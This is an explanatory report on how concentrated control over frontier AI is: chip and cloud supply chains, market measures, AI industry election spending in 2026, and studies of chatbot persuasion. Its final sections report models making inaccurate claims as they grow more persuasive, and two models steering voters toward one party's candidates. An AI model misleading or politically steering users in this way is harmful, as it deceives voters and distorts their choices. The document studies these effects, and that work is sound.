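# Public scrutiny of concentrated control over frontier AI development

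## Who controls frontier AI, and how concentrated is that control?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Those in use in late 2026 answer questions, write and run software, and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models. The best-known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are some way behind them.

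Control over frontier AI is concentrated when a few organisations decide how to build the models, what the models do and who gets access. The companies that build them make choices that affect many people who have no say, such as how a model answers a question about an election, or which hospitals and banks may use it. People disagree about how concentrated control is now, and the answer depends a good deal on what one measures.

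### Making a frontier model

A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called weights. During training, the model reads text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which can take more than 100 days, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index. This takes an enormous amount of compute, the computing power used to train and run models. The developer chooses which websites, books and languages to include and what to filter out.

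The result can continue almost any passage, but it makes a poor assistant, so the developer adjusts it in a second stage called post-training. People or other AI models compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like those marked better. The developer's staff decide what counts as better, including whether the model should give an opinion on abortion if a user asks for one, and how much it should explain about the way a virus spreads. Their decisions affect everyone who uses the model.

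How a developer releases a model affects how much control it keeps. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a programming interface (API). Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, though its training data and code may be secret. A fully open model also includes the data and training code. A developer can reprice, retrain or withdraw a closed model at short notice, but it cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. In 2025, API access was the most common arrangement among the models Stanford HAI counted (45 of 95).

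A frontier AI developer decides what data to use, what rules of behaviour to set for its model, what safety tests it runs, when to release the model, which customers to serve and how much to publish. Laws limit some of these choices, but within those limits the developer decides alone.

### What counts as public scrutiny

Public scrutiny means that people who do not answer to a developer examine it and make their results public. For example, three groups might test whether a model gives real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. The developer's own staff may test this carefully and publish a long document, but they answer to the company, which decides which results to include. A government institute's staff do not answer to the company, but if they run the test under a confidentiality agreement, voters, journalists and other scientists never see the result and cannot tell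 whether the institute did the job well. A university team that runs the test and publishes its method and scores is doing public scrutiny, even if its test is the weakest of the three.

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), a policy paper, treats resources, expertise and independence as requirements for outside examination. It recommended at least six months of external scrutiny or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) before the deployment of the frontier models of that time. Its standard for independence is stricter than the everyday one and depends on who selects and pays the examiners, who sets the scope and methods, what access the examiners get, and what they may do afterwards. By that standard, an outside firm that the developer picks, pays and can silence with a non-disclosure agreement is not very independent.

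### Chips, data centres and money

Frontier AI depends on a chain of suppliers, and the most concentrated links are in chip production, far upstream of products such as chatbots. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each link is. A single company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, does about 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working AI chip. Three firms supply all of the specialized high-speed memory used in these chips.

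In 2023, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, held 90% of the market for graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip most AI runs on, according to the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026). Stanford HAI puts Nvidia's share of the world's total AI compute at a little over 60%, with that total including chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

Ownership of the finished machines is concentrated too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In the market for renting computers, the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google has changed little. It rose from 61% in the third quarter of 2023 to 63% two years later, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). By the third quarter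 of 2026 it was back to 61%, with Amazon at 26%, Microsoft at 19% and Google at 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, entered the top ten providers that quarter, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

The companies that train frontier models overlap only partly with those that own the computers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier teams inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. These estimates are rough, mainly because it is unclear how Google and Meta divide their machines between frontier models and other work, such as choosing which posts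 and adverts people see.

The share could also rise quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% and grow a third faster than the world total each year, they reach about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Epoch AI presents this as a naive illustration, and chip production and investment may not grow fast enough to sustain it. Demand for machines is already strong enough that Anthropic has agreed to rent a whole data centre, and part of another, from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year.

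Investment is also concentrated in a few companies. OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion in the first nine months of 2026, together about a third of global venture investment, according to CB Insights data cited in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). The five biggest US technology companies spent even more, with $400 billion of capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

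### Who makes the models

Stanford HAI reports that industry produced 87 of 95 "notable" AI models in 2025, or 91.6%. Universities produced one on their own, collaborations between companies and universities produced five, and other bodies produced two.

This number measures the dominance of companies over universities, and it would be the same if 87 different companies had made one model each. The counts for individual companies are a better measure of concentration among them. OpenAI made 19 of the models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, which together make up 44% of the total.

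The list is also selective, because Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand for reasons such as a technical advance, historical importance or many citations. A model with a hundred million users counts the same as one that mostly interests specialists. The totals also change. The full chapter counts 50 notable models from the US and 30 from China in 2025, while the Stanford HAI web summary of the same chapter now gives 59 and 35. Neither problem casts doubt on the broad finding that hardly anyone outside industry makes these models. One reason is that universities are short of compute.

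### Why training favours large firms

Training a model is a large one-time cost, and each later use costs little. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of language model prices, puts the training cost between $1 million and $400 million.

In a hypothetical example, two firms each spend $300 million on training and $1 to process each million tokens. The large firm sells a billion of these million-token units, so training adds 30 cents to each and its average cost is $1.30. The small firm sells a tenth as many, so training adds $3 to each and its average cost is $4. If the large firm charges $1.50, it makes a profit, but the small firm loses $2.50 on every unit if it matches that price. The small firm can survive only if it trains far more cheaply, charges more for something special, or finds investors who will cover its losses.

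Du's data are loosely consistent with this. Across 18 models, a 1% higher training cost was associated with only a 0.43% higher usage price, as one would expect if developers spread the fixed cost over many customers. With so few models, the estimate is of borderline statistical significance, and it is not significant under the stricter of Du's two calculations.

Besides cost, the OECD points to other advantages, including scarce specialists, data from existing users that helps improve the next model, and the growing use of AI to improve AI. It also stresses vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of the supply chain. A firm that owns the data centre, the model and the office software can favour its own model at every stage, and customers may find it inconvenient to leave.

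Cheaper training is the main thing that could undo this concentration. Du compares DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that cost $5.4 million to train, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which cost $340 million. Du attributes the gap to the design of DeepSeek's model, which activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's cost advantage, since the $5.4 million excludes earlier research and experiments, and GPT-4.5 used about 115 times as much compute. Still, a firm with a fraction of the budget built a model that people wanted to use.

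### The evidence of competition

An OECD brief found many new developers and falling prices in the market for language models, close to the opposite of what one would expect if a few firms had firm control. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers rose from 9 to 47 and the number of models on offer from 22 to 453. Prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80%. Eight developers now offer the best performance available at some given price, up from two three years ago, and a model usually keeps that position for only a few months.

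That is good evidence that customers have choices, but weaker evidence about the very top of the market, because most of the 47 are not frontier developers and a cheap, middling model can be the best available at its price. The OECD itself calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning a few sellers dominate it, and expects the risks to competition to grow. It adds that AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens per task, so a customer's bill can rise while the price per token falls. Du found that prices fell steadily for cheap and mid-priced models but showed no clear trend for the most expensive ones.

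Chinese open-weight models may be the strongest part of the case. Akimitsu reports that they drew about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to the model they choose, against 33% for US developers. These figures exclude people using the ChatGPT app and businesses with direct contracts, such as a bank that buys from Anthropic, so they probably overstate the share of cheap open models in AI use as a whole. Besides their price, these models matter here because a company that has downloaded one can change how it behaves, and the original developer cannot cut off the company's access.

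Control over open models has become less concentrated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traced downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found that concentration was high until late 2022, then fell sharply as organisations in more countries and eventually unaffiliated individuals joined in.

### How both sides can be right

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in percent. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Under the US Department of Justice's merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

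Now take three imaginary firms that sell the most capable models, with 40%, 30% and 30% of that market:

40² + 30² + 30² = 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400

Someone objects that customers also buy from ten smaller firms whose models are nearly as good. In this wider market the three firms hold 20%, 15% and 15%, and the ten hold 5% each:

20² + 15² + 15² + 10 × 5² = 400 + 225 + 225 + 250 = 1,100

These numbers are illustrative, but the effect is general. The three firms have the same customers and sales in both calculations, but one score is nearly double the official threshold and the other is well below it. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. The narrow market is as concentrated as one with about three equal-sized firms, and the wide market is as concentrated as one with about nine.

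A good part of the disagreement about AI depends on how the market is defined. Akimitsu suggests drawing the boundary where it becomes hard to substitute one product for another. That seems right, and it gives different answers for different buyers. A shop that wants its customer emails sorted can use any of dozens of models, but a bank that wants to find the flaws in its software before criminals do may need one of the two or three best. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, used OpenRouter data from 2025 to calculate the index separately for each kind of use. A small number of commercial providers dominated some uses, including programming, translation, and legal and health questions.

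The published scores for the industry vary accordingly. Akimitsu gives these, as of July 2026:

| Layer | Largest share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models on OpenRouter | 19% (top provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
| High-speed memory for AI chips | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

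Du gets a higher score for models, 2,086 in early 2026, down from 4,558 three years earlier. Du calls the newer figure "moderately concentrated" based on an old threshold of 2,500, but the market is still highly concentrated under the current threshold. The source of Du's market shares is unclear, so the exact score should be treated with caution. Changing the unit makes an even bigger difference. When Akimitsu counted the frontier models that each company released in 2025, the index was around 490. When the models were grouped by country, the index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026 (on a partial year), because nearly all the developers are in the US or China.

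Akimitsu concludes that the public debate has focused on the least concentrated part of the industry. That complaint is fair when the concern is the supply of chips, but less persuasive when the concern is who controls what AI does. ASML could stop the production of advanced chips, but it has no say in how a chatbot answers a question about immigration. People at the model's developer decide that, and they would be just as free to decide it if there were thirty developers instead of five.

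Competition helps to some extent because dissatisfied customers can leave, but it mostly improves what customers notice and pay for, such as price and speed. A voter affected by the political information a model gives their neighbours is not a customer in that sense and has no subscription to cancel. Whether spreading control more widely would help is therefore partly separate from whether the market is competitive.

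### From control to public influence

Control over a product turns into influence over public life by at least five routes.

The most familiar way for companies to gain political influence is to spend money on election campaigns, lobbyists, think tanks and university grants. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market. The OECD has a similar worry about lobbying by dominant firms that operate at several levels of the AI industry.

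Control over a model's answers gives its developer a means of influence that few earlier industries had. A newspaper owner can set an editorial line, but readers can see it, and everyone gets the same page. A model answers each person privately, and one change in post-training can slightly shift millions of answers, even if nobody intends it.

Expertise gives developers a less visible kind of influence. Legislators who want to regulate frontier models need advice from people who understand them, and many of those people work for the developers. An official may ask a company what is technically feasible and have no good way to check the answer.

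Developers also decide who gets a model early, at what price, and what users may do with it, including whether researchers may test it for faults. In 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos models to a selected group of companies, citing cybersecurity. The OECD gives this as an example of how early partnerships can confer an "undue competitive advantage". The security reason may have been sound, but a private company still chose which organisations got the models first.

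Secrecy is the last route. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only 4 with open-source code. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how many weights the model has, how much data it was trained on or how long training took. Formal transparency scores, covered in a later section, are attempts to measure how much information is withheld. Some secrecy protects trade secrets or keeps dangerous details from criminals. But secrecy also means that a developer could change how its model answers questions about AI regulation, and outsiders would have to detect the change from the answers alone.

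## Can AI companies' money decide elections?

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first big test of AI money in political campaigns. Two networks of campaign groups, one favoring light regulation and the other stricter rules, spent more than $100 million between them. Both were financed largely by people and companies that profit from AI. The results give little sign that either network decided many general-election races. It is harder to tell whether they swung primaries or made legislators more cautious about AI.

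### How outside money works

US federal law caps what a person may give to a candidate and bars companies from giving to candidates. A super PAC, however, may raise and spend unlimited sums from individuals and companies, as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law. Super PACs grew out of *Citizens United v. FEC*, a 2010 Supreme Court ruling that companies may spend without limit on elections if they act independently of candidates.

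Some nonprofits may also pay for political adverts, and they generally don't have to name their donors. Critics call this spending "dark money". If a donor's money reaches a super PAC through a nonprofit, the super PAC's report may list only the nonprofit. Nonprofits also run issue adverts, which promote a policy without asking for a vote. Leading the Future, the network that wants light regulation, set up the nonprofit Build American AI to run such adverts, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

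### Who paid, and what they wanted

Leading the Future, a political network started in August 2025, wants a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws (preemption). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its main donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. One arm, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans.

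Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded Public First to oppose it. Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes any federal law that would block state rules without putting adequate ones in their place. It too has an arm for each party. Its largest known backer is Anthropic, which had given $40 million by November, according to Gage. The money went to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, and Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending it on elections, as Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money.

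Both companies can therefore say that they did not pay for election adverts, but the distinction is weak. Brockman gives in a "personal capacity" while OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* is somewhat sceptical of that separation. Anthropic's gift can pay for a nonprofit's staff, research and issue adverts, which frees more of the other donors' money for elections. Outsiders cannot check how much this matters because Public First Action does not publish a list of its donors.

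### Money raised and money spent

The sums that groups announce are a poor guide to what reaches voters. In April 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By early summer it had spent only $23.5 million, according to a count of federal filings cited by KERA News (2026). After the election, NDTV Profit put its spending at $54 million or more, and Stan noted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that the group still had just over $20 million in the bank.

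That leaves a gap of up to $65 million. Some of it may have gone to the nonprofit, and some may have been pledges that donors did not keep. Brockman, for example, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Public First Action had raised about $80 million by the summer, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms.

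The FEC's records show much less, with $27.9 million from Leading the Future and its allies and $44.4 million from all the groups that favour regulation, several of which are separate from Public First. These figures cover only independent expenditures, such as adverts and mailings that openly urge people to vote for or against a candidate. A group's own total can also include staff, polling and issue adverts.

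### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The seat is safely Democratic, so the winner would almost certainly go to Congress. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to elect him. Three AI-focused groups together spent nearly $19 million on his behalf, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Transformer reported that a watchdog group had raised concerns about another pro-Bores super PAC, Dream NYC, which it said was close enough to his campaign that the two might have coordinated illegally. Dream NYC's donors included staff from Anthropic and OpenAI.

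Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. An opponent of Leading the Future, quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), put the gap at a few thousand votes and argued that a backlash against the adverts had helped Bores. In its own statement, Leading the Future said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework.

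Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat, but AI-related money favoured him by about two to one, and the winner did not oppose regulation. One race is not enough to establish whether money decided the result. The attacks may have caused his loss, Public First's adverts may have turned a little-known state legislator into a serious contender, or the two campaigns may have cancelled each other out.

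The race led the networks to largely withdraw from close contests. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of FEC records. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor that Leading the Future had named, said he would not give again.

### The general election

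Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed and 10 of the 17 Public First backed. Two of Leading the Future's races, including one for a Senate seat in Mississippi, were still too close to call.

Leading the Future's biggest general-election bet was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Donald Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on the race in the final weeks. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Graham got 46.5% of the vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The network also lost the two competitive House races it entered, in Montana and North Carolina.

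Public First's results divided mostly by party. Gage lists four Democrats it supported who won, including Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws. Four of the Republicans it supported lost, though others won, including Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. The network had the same general aim in both parties, so the national swing to the Democrats explains the divide better than the money does.

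The same caution applies to the industry's fiercest opponents. Two other super PACs, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against candidates they saw as too close to the AI industry, and all of their general-election targets lost. Nearly all were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. One, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat, so his defeat is harder to attribute to the national swing.

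Voters were hostile to AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Local measures to restrict data centres passed in 40 of 41 places. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that about half of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only tightened zoning or approval rules.

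The 56% is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who had already decided to vote against the Republicans could easily agree, when asked, that AI was a major factor too. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Voters also had other strong reasons to vote against the president's party, including the war in Iran and the cost of living, and that party usually loses seats in midterms.

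### Why win rates prove little

Suppose a group backs 48 candidates and its money has no effect whatsoever. Forty of them are in safe seats and have a 98% chance of winning, and the other eight have even chances. The expected number of winners is:

40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.5 = 39.2 + 4 = 43.2

So a group could advertise a success rate of 90% without changing any result. Leading the Future's 41 out of 48, about 85%, is slightly lower. That doesn't mean its money hurt its candidates, since these odds are made up and luck alone would typically move the number of wins by one or two.

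If the money worked quite well, raising the eight close candidates' chances from 50% to 60%, the expected number of winners would rise by 0.8, to 44.0. That increase would be too small to distinguish from chance. With 100 even contests, the same effect would raise expected wins from 50 to 60, while chance would typically move the total by about five, so the effect would begin to show. Detecting it would take more races in a year like 2026, when close contests tended to go the same way.

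A spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, about what would be expected by chance.

A loss doesn't prove that the money had no effect, either. Leading the Future's allies helped Graham because she was struggling, and she might have lost by more without them.

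### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would come from comparing people who saw the adverts with similar people who did not. A super PAC could choose ten television markets at random, run its adverts there, hold them back in ten others, and compare the results, but it has little reason to publish what it finds. Outsiders can sometimes make a similar comparison when a congressional district is split between two television markets, because neighbours choose between the same candidates but see different numbers of adverts. If a candidate did two points better on the side with heavy advertising, after allowing for how each side had voted before, that would be evidence that the adverts had an effect. This method would not work for Bores, whose district lies within a single market.

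The size of the effect also matters, since two points would decide a race that ended 50.5 to 49.5 but not one that ended 60 to 40. Even convincing evidence that adverts work would not show that voters agreed with the donors about AI. One tech industry super PAC ran adverts about immigration enforcement, and someone who votes on that issue has not expressed an opinion about preemption.

### Spending as a warning to legislators

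A super PAC may also get results without changing any votes. Before the New York primary, White argued in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the spending was mainly meant to send a message to other candidates who might take a position on AI regulation. If an $8 million campaign against one legislator persuaded thirty others to drop their bills, it would cost about $270,000 for each legislator persuaded, most of whom would never see an advert against them.

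The cryptocurrency industry is the usual precedent. In 2024 it helped elect dozens of friendly lawmakers, who later helped pass a law it wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the dollar. But fear of the industry's money did not always win lawmakers' votes. In September 2026 the Senate voted against advancing its next big bill, according to CNA's *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, had claimed credit for Sherrod Brown's 2024 defeat in Ohio, but he won a Senate seat in the midterms that followed the vote, despite more than $60 million of crypto money against him.

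The threat of AI industry spending was probably a weaker deterrent after November than before. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of industry super PACs, and Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members would fear voters more than pro-AI spending. Supporting a candidate also did not guarantee loyalty. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then came out for state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

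Still, blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. Most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, so 41 senators can stop it, and a group that mainly wants to prevent strict rules does not need to frighten a majority.

Deterrence is hard to study because bills that legislators are afraid to introduce leave no record. Researchers could compare the bills sponsored before and after the campaign against Bores, and check whether legislators facing difficult primaries became more cautious than those with secure seats. Testimony from legislators or their staff about abandoned bills would also help. Without such evidence, the deterrence claim is plausible but unproven.

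### The case for reform

The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, thinks the harm goes well beyond the results of individual races. Its case study *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and dark-money groups before the midterms, following the crypto industry's example. It argues that such money helps decide who can afford to run, what candidates talk about and what they support once elected, and that it drowns out everyone else. Win rates don't capture the effect on who runs, because they leave out people who couldn't afford to enter a race.

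The group proposes stronger disclosure rules, stricter enforcement of the ban on coordination, and an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. In May 2026 it filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that Think Big and American Mission had hidden how they spent their money by paying through shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

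AI money now funds two opposing political networks. That is healthier than having it all on one side, and a candidate who wants strict rules for frontier models can now find a rich supporter. But both networks are enthusiastic about AI and get much of their money from fortunes made in it, so a candidate who wants to halt the building of data centres would probably get little from either. Voters may end up choosing between two sets of rules that different parts of the industry can accept.

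Others point out that AI money was small by the standards of 2026. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk alone put in more than $445 million, much of it in Texas, where his candidate for the Senate lost. Musk is an odd example, though, because he is part of the AI industry himself through his company SpaceX, which owns the frontier developer xAI. He also has many political interests besides AI, so it would be wrong to count the whole sum as AI money.

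Voters rejected the AI industry's candidates in most of the close races, which is perhaps the best evidence that its money can't reliably decide elections. Before the election, an official at the Campaign Legal Center had told Scripps News that the spending was "absolutely working", but in some places it may have helped the other side by giving it something to campaign against. Voters' resistance depends on their noticing and caring, so it may be much weaker on a technical question, such as the wording of a preemption clause, or in a year when AI is not in the news.

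Free-speech law is the main obstacle to the boldest reform, limiting independent political spending. Under *Citizens United*, paying for a political advert is a form of speech, and the Court held that spending does not corrupt a candidate who has no part in it. The Campaign Legal Center answers that unlimited spending by a few donors undermines the First Amendment by drowning out everyone else's speech. Removing the framework would require the Court to reverse itself or the country to amend its constitution. Disclosure is a more realistic aim, since the same ruling upheld disclosure requirements by eight votes to one. Stronger rules could require both Public First Action and Build American AI to name the donors behind their political work.

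## Can the models themselves sway voters?

A chatbot could affect an election in three ways. Someone could instruct it to persuade people, it could lean towards one party without being told to, or it could give voters false information, such as the wrong registration deadline. Researchers have measured persuasion in large experiments, but the tests for political bias and factual errors are newer and rougher.

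Estimates of how many people use chatbots for election information vary. A Pew survey found that 8% of US adults had done so, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. Of those, 76% looked for candidates' positions and 40% wanted help with choosing. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) cites a September survey by a political consultants' foundation that put the figure at about one in five voters. One man in West Virginia told NPR that he had spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT.

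### Models told to persuade

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before three national elections. In the US experiment, 2,306 people placed themselves on a 100-point scale between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, chatted with a model randomly assigned to argue for one of the two, and then placed themselves on the scale again. The two groups ended up 2.9 points further apart than they would otherwise have been. Because that gap combines the effects of both models, each one moved people by less than 2.9 points.

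The effects were much larger in Canada (10.0 points) and Poland (9.9) in 2025, probably because most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump. A side experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics fits this explanation. Among 193 people without an extreme view on it, those who talked to a model arguing for the measure ended up 23 points from those who talked to a model arguing against it. This matters because some of the voters NPR interviewed used chatbots mainly for minor races with little news coverage, where people have the weakest opinions.

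More than a month later, about a third of the shift in the US participants' candidate preference remained. If everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their original preference, about a quarter would have remained. There is good evidence that some of the shift lasted, but the amount is uncertain because a simpler comparison of the two groups at follow-up found a gap small enough to be due to chance.

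Much of the models' effect on voters came from factual claims. When the researchers told the models to avoid facts and evidence, the gap fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. Some of these claims were false, and models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries, according to *Nature*'s press release on the study.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) looked at what makes a model persuasive. It reports three experiments with a combined sample of 76,977 UK adults. Participants talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for about nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared these participants' opinions with those of a control group.

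The largest gains, up to 51%, came from extra training. The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. So a campaign doesn't need a frontier developer's permission or computers to build a persuasive chatbot.

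Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence also raised the average effect, from 8.3 points to 10.6. Giving it personal information about the user, which many people worry about most, added less than one point.

Two versions of GPT-4o also differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, although they were the same size and only OpenAI's post-training had changed. The researchers estimated that training a model with 100 times as much compute would add slightly less than that. OpenAI may not have been aiming for political persuasiveness, and its users had no way of noticing the change.

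The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told to use real facts.

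### Compared with adverts and human experts

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign adverts using two experiments with 19,145 people in total. Chatting with a model raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while watching a campaign video raised it by 13.5. Chatting with a model also raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with about 6 for an advert. The advert figure comes from an earlier study, and the researchers adjusted it to fit the new sample.

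The comparison makes the chatbots look somewhat better than they are. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the model. A television advert also reaches people who would never start a conversation about the minimum wage.

In the second experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive model (18.7 points), followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 (15.6), Google's Gemini 3 (14.7) and xAI's Grok 4 (11.8). These estimates are imprecise, but Claude also came first and Grok last in the earlier experiment, which mostly used older models. Telling the models to use facts made Claude more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect. This contradicts the earlier finding that facts help in general, and it means that a test of one developer's model is a poor guide to another's.

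The models almost never refused to argue for the side they were given. In the second experiment, one Claude conversation out of several thousand ended with the model discussing both sides instead. Developers could train models to decline such requests more often, but that would be a serious drawback for students, journalists and campaigners, who have good reasons to ask for a one-sided argument.

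*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of several models and people in 18,978 conversations. On average, the models shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash.

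Speed seems to explain most of the models' advantage. A model wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the model only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. People's sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate.

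The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A conversation in March would probably do little for a candidate in November, but one in the last week of October might help.

The study also raises the issue of concentrated control, because even if every campaign could buy the same model, the developer would still decide which positions it will argue for. A developer whose model argued well for a data centre and refused to argue against it would be taking a side without spending anything on adverts.

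### Models that lean without being told to

In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 congressional and governors' races, and told them to give one name without hedging. Grok named Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol named Democrats in 97%, IBTimes UK reported. The two models chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

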